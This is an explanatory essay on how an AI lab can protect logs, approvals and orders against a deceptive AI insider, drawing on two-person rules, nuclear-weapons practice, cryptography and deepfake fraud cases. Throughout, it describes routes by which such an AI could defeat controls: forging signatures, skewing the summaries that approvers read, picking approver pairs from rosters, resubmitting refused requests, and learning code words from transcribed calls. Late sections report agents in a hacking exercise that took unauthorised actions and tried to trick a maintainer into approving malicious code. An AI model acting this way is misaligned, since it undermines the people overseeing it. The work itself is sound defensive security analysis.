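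Without special storage, a lab can protect a log from later editing by publishing hashes. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. The lab needs to protect only the latest hash, which it can publish where many people will keep a copy. The American company Surety began printing such hashes in the classified pages of *The New York Times* in 1995. A lab could instead write the latest hash in the bound book each evening, where one 64-character line would cover a million entries.

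The AI system could still alter entries made since the last published hash, so an hourly hash gives it less time than a daily one. The lab also has to trust the hash method and rely on someone to check the records against the published hashes. Publishing a hash can also leak information. If a record says only "approved" or "rejected", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches, so the lab should add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

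Digital signatures show who issued a record. The signer produces a signature with a secret number, called the private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone or something used the private key, but not that a person read the document. If an AI system can send files to the lab's signing service, it may be able to get a valid signature on a false record without seeing the key.

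Anthropic has begun checking models while they run, which a hash in a safe can't do. The October 2026 update to its roadmap describes a prototype for "inference verification", which checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) While building the prototype, the company began signing all its internal traffic of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The signing has already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

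That glitch is modest evidence that the signing can detect a fault nobody planted, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform against an AI insider trying to avoid it. Anthropic still has to trust the signing keys, the checking software and its original choice of weights. A model with a backdoor would pass the check, because its harmful answers would come from the approved weights.

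Anthropic also plans to create central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, a plan it calls "eyes on everything". No human team could read that much, and an AI system might notice a pattern spread over thousands of entries. But the plan relies on the records being complete and on the AI analyst reporting what it finds. The analyst should be a different model from the one it monitors, to reduce the risk that both fail for the same reason. People should also read a random sample of the original entries, including some that the analyst marked as harmless.

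Labs do not yet have much settled practice to follow here. NIST, NSA and CISA list securing the monitors and preserving evidence as separate steps in handling an AI incident, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still includes monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### How far to rely on signatures

Digital signatures are secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Anyone who could do so could sign anything in the owner's name, including a backdated approval. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was using HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026)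 that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. It recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice, so anyone can run the code and confirm that it works.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer US methods that rest on different mathematics.

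Outsiders have used advice that the NSA published three days earlier to try to work out which algorithms the companies meant. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to list the methods they use for signatures, certificates and exchanging keys, and to look for several types in particular. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from those types that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. The NSA's list of types does not include RSA, an older method. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the advice similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Both readings are inferences, and RSA's absence from the list is not enough reason for a lab to treat it as safe.

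*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this could mean the attack works but few organisations can afford it. That would reassure an AI lab less than an online shop, because the companies made these discoveries with their own unreleased models, and a lab's models run on some of the largest computers in the world. An AI insider might therefore know how to forge a signature before the lab's security staff know it is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their internal models to stop them from helping to develop such attacks.

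Signatures are the only practical way to protect millions of routine records, but a critical approval shouldn't depend on a signature alone. If the lab also writes each critical approval's hash in the bound book on the day it is approved, someone who later breaks the signature method can forge a backdated approval, but the book will have no matching entry. The book also protects genuine old records, which would otherwise become doubtful once anyone could forge their signatures.

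The book depends on hashes, which are also mathematics. The NSA did not single out any hash method, but that is weak reassurance because the passage dealt only with signatures, certificates and key exchange. In a few more minutes, the engineers can write down a second hash from a method with a different design, such as SHA-3. A forger would then need to find one altered file that matches both hashes.

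Replacing the signature methods will take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A partial move gives little protection against forgery because, as Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only once no system trusts a vulnerable key. If a lab updates 99 servers and the hundredth still accepts the old signatures, a forger can send a false approval to that server.

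## Two-person rules in classified and nuclear work

The two engineers who sign the bound book are following a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in an action. Banks and railways used such rules long before armies did. Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017) traces the practice to at least 1855, when a British railway company was sending gold to Paris in safes with two locks. The company kept the keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train.

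Thieves still took the gold by copying both keys, one from a wax impression that a railway employee gave them and the other from a key in an unlocked cupboard. Officials in Boulogne discovered the theft when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London. Weighing the boxes exposed the theft because it didn't depend on who held the keys.

### Two people in a room and two separate approvals

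A lab can require two people to be present together or to approve an action separately. Requiring presence prevents unobserved physical acts, such as one engineer pulling a drive out of a server, and lets the two people help each other in an accident. A 1987 report on chemical munitions, which Pedersen cites, called for two people to stay within sight of each other partly so that each could watch the other for signs of poisoning.

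Having a second person present does less to prevent a bad decision, because the two engineers have usually had the same briefing and the junior one may defer to the senior one. Separate approval suits decisions better. Two managers in different offices can look at different evidence without hearing each other's opinion first, and one corrupt manager or one stolen password is not enough to get a request approved. But neither manager sees what the engineer at the keyboard does after approval.

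An AI insider has no body, so a rule requiring two people to be present restricts it only through the people it persuades or misleads. Requiring separate approvals restricts it more directly, as long as they aren't just recorded in a database it can edit. Two mechanical key switches avoid this problem. In the underground launch centres for America's Minuteman missiles, the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A launch also normally needs a second crew in another centre to turn its own keys, so the design combines presence with separate approval.

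Neither arrangement is much use if someone can coerce both people. In the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, armed robbers threatened to kill the two guards who each knew part of the vault's combination, whom an employee had identified for them. An AI system that can read a lab's calendars and duty rosters could identify the people in equivalent roles without an informant.

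### Nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys

The US Air Force marks the areas around its nuclear weapons as "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone. The two people who enter must both have passed a reliability programme, which covers areas such as mental health and trustworthiness, had safety training, and know the task. They must also be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act quickly. Pedersen points out that a 1979 Navy report on weapons security did not include this last requirement, and that once the Air Force had added it, watching a colleague work was no longer enough.

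By that standard, a security guard who watches an engineer type commands doesn't count as a second person. Few people at an AI lab could reliably spot one harmful line among hundreds as a colleague typed it. A lab could make the task easier by limiting the pair to a short list of commands that both have read beforehand, and having them stop if anything else appears on the screen.

The Department of Energy, which builds and dismantles the warheads, has a similar rule. Its manual distinguishes covering a zone from covering a person, which matters in a large room where two people could be forty metres apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that partners switch roles to reduce complacency. It also advises involving more than one person whenever tools or equipment change hands.

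Until at least 1987, the date of the study Pedersen cites, American missile submarines relied on their crews instead of code locks. The captain announced a launch order to everyone on board. Two teams of officers then checked it, and neither team could include the captain, the weapons officers or the navigator. Crew members with no part in the launch kept the keys and handed them over only after the check. A lab could copy this separation by barring the team that wants a training run from choosing who verifies it.

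Under these launch procedures, the US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the officers who receive the order confirm only that it is authentic, not that it is wise. A lab that copied this part of the system would be well protected against forged approvals but would have no protection against an AI system that had persuaded the manager to give a real one.

Engineers have also divided secrets between people, a method called split knowledge. A 1973 Sandia report describes how one man entered half of a nuclear weapon's code and another man entered the rest. On one five-digit lock, each man entered two digits and both could see the middle one. Each man therefore knew three of the five digits and had only 100 combinations left to try, instead of 100,000.

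A lab can split a code between two people so that neither part alone reveals anything about it. Suppose the code is 47192. The lab picks a random five-digit number, such as 83056, and gives it to Alice. It subtracts each of her digits from the matching digit of the code, adding 10 whenever the answer is negative, and gives the result, 64146, to Bob. Adding the two numbers digit by digit, and ignoring any tens, gives back 47192. Alice and Bob would each still have 100,000 possible codes to try on their own.

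Cryptographers use the same idea for much longer keys. In a more elaborate version, any three people out of seven, for example, can recover the key, so it can still be used if one person is ill or loses their part. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, requires at least three of seven appointed officers to attend before it uses the key that anchors the security of the internet's naming system.

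However well the lab divides a key, the parts have to be combined somewhere. If Alice and Bob type their numbers into a computer that the AI system controls, the AI will have the whole key. The parts should be combined inside a sealed device that uses the key without revealing it. The device should also show on its own screen what they are about to authorise, because otherwise they might sign a different file from the one they discussed.

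### The SL5 draft's rules

Thiergart and colleagues use both kinds of rule in their draft security standard for AI labs. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times in the draft's Red Zones, the shielded rooms from which staff can reach the protected network. Everyone else who enters, including vendors and staff vetted one level down, needs a continuous escort with top-level vetting, and the lab logs everything the escorted person does. Pairs of interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person.

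This rule would work in a server room at night much as it does in a missile silo, but an office with thirty engineers would satisfy it all day without anyone watching anyone else. A lab could use the Department of Energy's distinction between zones and people, applying the general rule to ordinary desk work and assigning a particular observer to anyone who opens a server cabinet.

The draft requires two people to approve operations on model weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Each lab decides which commands the rule covers, with emphasis on those that affect the most sensitive models or the keys protecting them. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule especially important because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. A lab can enforce the rule with split keys or with approval software. Split keys are safer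 against an AI insider because the AI may have helped write the approval software.

The draft also reproduces NIST's advice to rotate dual-authorisation duties so that two people have less chance to collude. NIST warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A lab can resolve this by requiring two people to start something risky but only one to stop it. Anyone on duty should be able to pull the power disconnect without a second approval.

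The guidance on dual authorisation does not call for the two approvers to look at different evidence. Thiergart and colleagues do, however, want the two encryption devices on each cable between sites to come from different suppliers. Two managers who read the same report are at least as likely to fail together as two devices from the same supplier.

### How much the second person adds

Suppose each of two people misses a bad request 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Real mistakes are rarely independent, because both people may be tired at the end of the same shift or may have taken the same incomplete training course.

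Reactor engineers developed a simple formula for this problem in the 1970s, when they needed to know how often a pump and its backup would fail together. If *p* is the chance that one person misses a bad request, and β (the Greek letter beta) is the share of those misses with a cause that affects both people, the chance that both miss it is about

βp + ((1−β)p)²

The term βp is the chance that the shared cause makes both people fail. The rest of each person's error rate, (1−β)p, comes from independent mistakes, and squaring it gives the chance that both people make one on the same request. The formula double-counts a tiny overlap between the two terms, which makes no practical difference here.

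If *p* is 10% and β is 30%, the shared term is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, and the independent term is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. About 3.5% of bad requests therefore get past both people, three and a half times the 1% expected if their mistakes were fully independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Bad requests that both people miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 30% | 35 |
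| 50% | 53 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 100% | 100 |

Adding more people barely helps once the shared cause accounts for most misses. With β at 30%, a third approver with the same weaknesses reduces the misses from 35 per 1,000 to about 30, and adding more approvers can't bring them below 30. Reducing β to 10% would cut two people's misses to 18 per 1,000. Training both people until each misses only 5% would instead cut them to about 16.

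An AI insider can deliberately create a shared cause of error, for example by leaving a failed safety test out of a summary that both the manager and the second approver read. Careful readers will then miss the problem about as often as careless ones, so the 10% figure no longer applies. The second signature makes people more confident in the approval but adds almost no protection.

If the second approver instead repeats some of the tests on an isolated machine, that person might still miss the problem 10% of the time. Because the manager will nearly always miss it, the pair will also miss it about 10% of the time. This is much better than nearly 100%, but the lab effectively has only one checker. To get near 1%, both people need evidence that the AI system did not select, preferably from different sources. For example, the manager could interview the engineers who ran the tests while the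 second approver reads the raw results saved before the summary existed.

The formula also treats bad requests as if they arrived at random, like pump failures. An AI insider can choose the hour, the subject and the wording most likely to get past both people. A lab's estimate of β from honest mistakes is therefore a lower limit on the β for an AI insider.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The Pentagon's inspector general later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million. That June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators, the staff who run its computers. Two-person access to data centres became one of 40 measures in a campaign called Secure-the-Net.

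In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) gives a less favourable account. Auditors examined seven measures they considered especially important for security and judged that the agency had implemented two, partly implemented two, and not effectively implemented three.

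Two-person access was among the partial successes. Staff followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter the data centres, but the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. These sites were not a statistical sample, so the proportion may not hold across the agency's data centres. An unlocked rack weakens a two-person rule because one person can reach a machine while the other is briefly inattentive.

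The auditors also found that, before the campaign, the NSA had not known how many people had privileged access, which gives more control over its systems than ordinary users have. Officials had kept the list in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Without a reliable list, nobody could be sure that both members of a pair were authorized. The agency withdrew access from many people and made them reapply, and the number with access then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) says the agency culled its administrators, which fits the initial withdrawals but not the later increase.

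The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA had acted before it assessed its risks or planned how to measure progress, and that it had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly done. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that no single measure could remove the insider threat. The auditors accepted that nobody can eliminate the risk, but they did not change their findings.

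Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, lists the same shortcoming in almost the same words, which suggests that this was an old finding the agency had not yet resolved rather than a new one. Either way, the NSA, one of the world's most security-conscious organisations, had still not fully implemented the rule more than eight years after announcing it.

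It is also unclear how much two-person access to data centres would have hindered Snowden, since an administrator can often copy files from a desk without entering the data centre. An AI insider could often do the same. A rule that two people must approve every transfer to a removable drive addresses that risk better.

People also break two-person rules to be helpful. In 1904 a committee of American bankers complained that attendants often handled both keys to a customer's safe deposit box, at times with the customer out of sight. It blamed the attendants' "extreme courtesy" or the customers' laziness. Kelly (2025), in *Control & Computer Security*, similarly attributes many security mistakes to people taking shortcuts to get their work done. His interviewer, Buck Shlegeris, mentions that Snowden asked colleagues for their passwords and told them he needed them for his job. Snowden has denied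 tricking his co-workers.

Kelly, a retired FBI agent, says a shared password would no longer be enough on classified systems, because they all now require another form of identification. AI assistants create a new version of the problem. If two managers let copies of the same model clear their routine approvals, the software will record two people's consent even though no person has read the request.

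### Six nuclear missiles at Minot

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. All of them should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one of the two racks still had their nuclear warheads.

Planners had substituted one rack for another, but nobody had updated the schedule the handling crew was using. The crew should have inspected every missile before moving it but did not. The control centre approved the move without checking the rack's status in its records, and the loading crew did not check the warheads. The next morning the aircraft's navigator inspected only the rack with the dummy warheads, then signed for all twelve missiles as unarmed.

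For about 36 hours, nobody knew that six nuclear warheads were missing. The bomber carrying them stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Louisiana and stood there for about nine more hours before a ground crew noticed that some of the missiles looked different.

If five people or teams each miss a problem 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. One incident can't show what the true rate was, but the checks at Minot were clearly not independent. Each crew had reason to think an earlier crew had checked the missiles. Everyone also believed the missiles were unarmed, so no one applied the precautions for nuclear weapons, including guards and two-person teams.

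An AI lab could make the same mistake if its two-person rule applies only to requests labelled critical. An AI system that fills in the label could describe a change to the safety filters as routine maintenance, and the request would never reach the second person. The lab could instead base the rule on something the label can't affect, such as which machine the request concerns. It should also have someone pick a few "routine" requests at random and examine them as if they were critical.

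### Why more safeguards can make things worse

Three years before Minot, the political scientist Scott Sagan explained how adding safeguards can make a system less safe. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argued that planners count the benefit of each added safeguard but overlook how it can weaken the others. He did not oppose backups in general.

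An additional safeguard may fail for the same reason as the existing ones, or create a new way for the system to fail. For example, each new guard at a nuclear site is another potential insider threat. If each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one of twenty is willing is about 18%. Two-person rules are meant to solve this by ensuring that one traitor can't succeed alone, but traitors can find each other. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her after reportedly arranging to be on duty together.

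Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. A person who knows that a colleague will check the same request may look less closely, and so may the colleague. Under the common-cause formula with β at 30%, two people who each miss 10% of bad requests together miss 3.5%. If having a partner makes each of them careless enough to miss 24%, together they miss about 10%, the same as one careful person working alone.

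Sagan's remaining concern was that people who feel protected take more risks. If researchers know that two people must approve every dangerous experiment, they may propose more of them and rely on the approvers to catch the bad ones. If the pair misses 3.5% of bad requests and the number of bad requests triples, slightly more would get through than did with a single approver. The space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-known example of misplaced trust in a backup. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and some engineers and managers relied on the second to hold if the first failed. On the cold morning of the launch in January 1986, both seals in one joint failed.

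These effects are plausible, but their size has to be measured, and Sagan's argument relies mostly on case studies. Accidents are also a misleading sample, because when a second person prevents a mistake, there is usually no investigation or report. The record therefore contains many more failures of two-person rules than successes.

### When a second person helps

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s and reached a more hopeful view of redundancy. Crews there launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck with surprisingly few serious accidents. Many people watch each landing from different positions and constantly tell one another what they see. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations if something looks wrong.

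The observers on a carrier differ from the crews at Minot in what they can do about a problem and in what they can see. Each observer looks at the aircraft itself, whereas most of the crews at Minot relied on a description of the missiles. In a lab, approvers should see evidence from different sources and write down their decisions before they talk to each other. If the second approver can see that the first has said yes, it is easier to agree than to object.

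The second person in a two-person rule must have real power to refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it. Arkhipov had little independent evidence, since he was hearing the same explosions from American warships above, but he could disagree because he was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and did not answer to the captain. The story rests largely on a fellow officer's later account, but it illustrates why a junior engineer who reports to the first approver is a poor choice for the second.

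Kelly suggests keeping the team that looks for insiders somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company separates its auditors from the people they audit. By the same reasoning, the pay and promotion of a lab's second approver should not depend on whether the training run goes ahead, and the approver's refusal should stop the run without proof that something is wrong.

A refusal also has to last. If an AI system can resubmit a rejected request to a new pair, and each pair has an independent 3.5% chance of missing the problem, the system has about an even chance of getting approval within twenty attempts. The lab should record refusals where the system can't delete them and show them to whoever reviews the next version. The lab also needs to recognise a reworded request as the same one, which is easier if each request has to name the exact file or machine it affects.

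Rotation makes it harder for two people to collude and for an AI system to learn how to persuade a particular pair. Suppose a lab has ten approvers, two of whom tend to agree to anything that sounds urgent. There are 45 possible pairs, so a random draw will pair those two about 2% of the time. If the AI system manages the duty roster, it can choose when to pair them. The lab can avoid this by drawing the pairs with dice.

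A small lab has few people to rotate, because the second person must understand the work to detect a mistake in it. If only three people know a system well enough to judge changes to it, the lab has three possible pairs. A fourth person who doesn't know the system could sign off on a change but couldn't judge it. The rule also takes staff time, and some researchers dislike it. Pedersen reports that biologists working with dangerous germs have resisted two-person rules as a burden, and many AI researchers come from a similar academic culture. A lab that reserves the rule for a few decisions has a better chance of finding approvers who are competent and willing to do the checking.

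## Confirming people and orders through a separate channel

A two-person rule assumes that both approvals come from the people named on them. When the two approvers work in different buildings, they usually learn of each other's decisions through messages, and an AI insider with access to the lab's systems may be able to forge those messages or imitate a voice. The lab therefore needs a way to check who gave an order without using the channel it arrived on.

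### Six ways to check

In a call-back, the person who receives an order hangs up, finds the sender's number on a printed list and calls it. This helps because a voice and a caller's number are both easy to fake, but answering a call to somebody else's phone is much harder. An attacker would have to steal the phone, divert the number or alter the list. The number shouldn't come from the message itself, or from an online directory that the AI system may be able to edit. Asking an open question also helps, because a busy manager may say yes to "Did you ask me to start the training run?" without thinking, but has to remember the order to answer "What did you ask me to start?"

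Meeting in person is the most reliable check against a system that has no body, as long as the two people already know each other. If a new engineer has seen the head of security only on video calls, someone who knows both should introduce them. An electronic badge is weaker proof, since the name and photograph on it come from a database.

Sealed codes suit urgent orders between people who can't meet. American missile crews keep such codes in a locked safe and compare them with the code in a launch order. In a lab, two people could roll ten-sided dice to generate six-digit codes, write out two copies of each by hand, and seal each copy in its own numbered envelope. The manager keeps one set and the engineer on duty keeps the other. To give an order, the manager opens the next envelope and reads out the code, and the engineer opens the envelope with the same number to check it. A guess has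 a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Each code works only once, so overhearing it doesn't help with the next order.

A sealed code doesn't contain the order itself, so a system that controls the phone line could let the code through and change the words around it, such as "stop" to "restart". Using a separate envelope for each kind of order prevents that swap, but the system could still change details, such as which computers to restart.

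A code word is easier to use because people can memorise it. Since December 2024, the FBI has advised families to agree on one as a defence against cloned voices. A second word can signal that someone is forcing the speaker to give the order. But people reuse code words, so anyone who hears one can use it too. If an AI system transcribes an office's meetings, saying the word aloud in one of them may be enough for the system to learn it.

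A question about a shared memory can also confirm a caller's identity. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. An AI insider that reads the company's email might have known the title, so in a lab the question has to be about something nobody wrote down.

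Two people on an encrypted call can detect an interceptor by reading short strings aloud to each other. Before the call, Alice's and Bob's phones set up a shared key by each sending the other a number. An interceptor can replace both numbers with its own. It then shares one key with Alice's phone and another with Bob's, and can listen to their words or change them as it passes them along. To check for this, each phone computes a short string from the numbers it sent and received, and Alice and Bob read out the strings on their screens. The strings match if nobody has interfered, but after interference a 16-bit string has only a one in 65,536 chance of matching.

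An interceptor could easily fake such a short string if it could try different numbers in private until the two strings matched, because a computer can try 65,536 numbers in seconds. ZRTP, a method of encrypting phone calls that Phil Zimmermann and two colleagues published in 2011, prevents this by making the first phone send a hash of its number before it sees the other phone's number. An interceptor must do the same, so it has to choose its number before it can work out the strings, and it gets only one guess per call.

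| String | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 |
| 16 bits, read as two words | 1 in 65,536 | about 45,000 |
| Six digits | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 690,000 |
| 20 bits, read as four letters or digits | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 730,000 |

These odds depend on how Alice and Bob compare the words and what they do after a mismatch. If they blame a mismatch on a bad line and redial, the interceptor gets another guess. If they compare only the first word, the interceptor's chance of going undetected rises to one in 256.

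The method also relies on Alice recognising Bob's voice. An interceptor with a good enough voice clone could replace the words as Bob says them, so that Alice hears the string shown on her own screen. That would have been very difficult in 2011, but a lab shouldn't assume it still is. Alice and Bob can avoid the problem by comparing strings face to face once and using an app that remembers the key and warns them if it changes. But if the AI system controls the software on either phone, comparing strings doesn't protect them, because the phone can display any string.

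### What makes a channel separate

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe how a website can use a second channel to check who is logging in, which is a closely related problem. The site sends a random secret over one channel and the person transfers it to the other, for example by typing a code from a phone into a web page. The secret must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. The site must also limit wrong guesses. Even if it allowed 100, an attacker would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

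Email does not count as a separate channel under NIST's rules, because someone may be able to open it with only a password, and attackers can intercept or reroute it. Calls and text messages over the public telephone network do count, but NIST restricts their use. It tells organisations to look for warning signs, such as a recently changed SIM card, and to offer an alternative.

Until recently, NIST also allowed a site to show a code on both channels and ask the person to press "approve" if the two matched. It no longer accepts this, because people pressed the button without comparing the codes. Some attackers sent so many requests that the victim approved one to make the requests stop. An AI insider could send requests all night, so a lab that confirms training runs with a button on the manager's phone should replace it with a code that the manager has to read and type.

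Some of the rules are too lenient for a lab worried about its own AI. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device does not leak information between them without the person's participation. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current edition also removed a ban on internet phone numbers. That is reasonable for someone logging in to a tax account from home. But an AI insider that controls a manager's laptop can falsify both an order and the call that confirms it if the laptop carries both.

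A lab's separate channel needs its own devices, such as a few cheap phones that have never joined the lab's network and that its software doesn't manage. It also needs its own directory, which can be the printed list of contacts. People should have to ask in person to change their number on that list. Otherwise an AI insider could request the change and later answer the call-back. NIST is similarly strict, and treats a new phone number as a new means of identification.

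The call must also be free of AI assistants. This is getting harder because phones and meeting software now offer to transcribe, summarise and translate calls and clean up the sound. An assistant that only listens can learn the code words, and one that processes the sound can in principle change what people hear. To check for this, the engineer setting up the channel can list every device and program between one person's mouth and the other's ear, and cross out any that the lab's AI runs on or helps to maintain. The channel is separate only if the call still works without the crossed-out items.

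Separate channels matter most during a break-in. In its ransomware guide, CISA tells staff to coordinate by phone or other out-of-band means, because attackers who learn they have been noticed may spread further or lock the files at once. The FBI and CISA have also reported that the criminal group Scattered Spider searched its victims' email and chat for discussion of the intrusion and joined the calls on which staff were planning their response. An AI insider that takes the minutes of security meetings would already have access to those plans.

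Someone may still be listening on a separate line. After Chinese state hackers got into several American telephone companies, CISA advised senior officials in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the companies carrying the messages can't read. An eavesdropper can do little harm by overhearing a call-back that only confirms an order, but could do a lot by overhearing a discussion of how to contain a rogue system. The lab should therefore keep encrypted phones charged and ready, since it might otherwise have to order them through a purchasing system it no longer trusts.

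### Faked executives, from Arup to 2026

The best-known case of a faked meeting dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but all of them were fakes. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

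The employee had doubts beforehand, but seeing familiar faces eased them. China Daily (2024) reported that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using publicly available video clips, so there was no real conversation. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting and sent further instructions by instant message. A single question would probably have exposed them. A senior police inspector quoted in The Standard said people don't ask because junior staff rarely interrupt their bosses and the fake boss is always in a hurry. According to a public warning from the Macao government, the fraud came to light only when staff contacted headquarters. That contact was an effective out-of-band check, but it came after 15 transfers had been made.

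Encryption does not establish who is speaking. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, through the encrypted app Signal. Officials said the attempts had failed. Signal stops outsiders from reading a message, but anyone can open an account and choose a display name. The ministers needed a trusted list of numbers as well as a private channel.

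On 5 November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men over a much larger scheme. The indictment, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), alleges that the men and their accomplices took about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Police arrested two in Spain and one in Britain, and the United States is seeking their extradition. None has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations.

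*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes a phone fraud that used two fake callers. A voice like the chief executive's told an employee about a confidential deal and said the company's lawyers would be in touch. Then a "lawyer" called with the bank details. A British technology company reportedly lost about $11.5 million this way, and a Missouri hospital system nearly $5 million. Heaton, who runs a technology advisory firm, argues that the fake lawyer was meant to stop anyone from checking.

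The second call must have felt like confirmation to the employee, since a different person from a different firm was telling the same story. But both calls came in from outside, and the first caller had vouched for the second. Employees have to place a call themselves to get a separate channel, no matter how many people call them. Calling the real law firm on a number from an old invoice would probably have ended the fraud.

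Listening carefully to a voice can't replace a check through a separate channel. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played real and cloned voices to volunteers, who mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. The volunteers recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another 2025 study, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of genuine recordings.

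The volunteers in these experiments mostly judged strangers' voices from short clips, and an employee who has worked with a manager for ten years might do better. But the volunteers knew that some of the voices were fake, and nobody was hurrying them. Voice cloning has also improved since then.

### Agents that tried to deceive a person

In all these frauds, people used AI as a tool. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had tried to deceive people without anyone asking them to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI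 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. This rate shouldn't be expected in an ordinary office, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But in some runs, agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

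*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports different conclusions from outside researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, considered the finding extremely serious because similar behaviour has appeared at several developers that all have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. For someone designing a confirmation procedure, both can be right, since a hard task may be enough to make an agent try to talk a person into something, even if it has no hidden agenda.

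The institute concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The reviewer who refused could examine the code, but an employee who gets an urgent call has only a voice and a story to judge, so the procedure should not depend on the employee becoming suspicious. The lab can make call-backs compulsory for a short list of orders and let nobody, including the chief executive, waive them. A junior engineer can then hang up on the boss and call back without feeling rude, because the rules require it.

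### The right person with the wrong information

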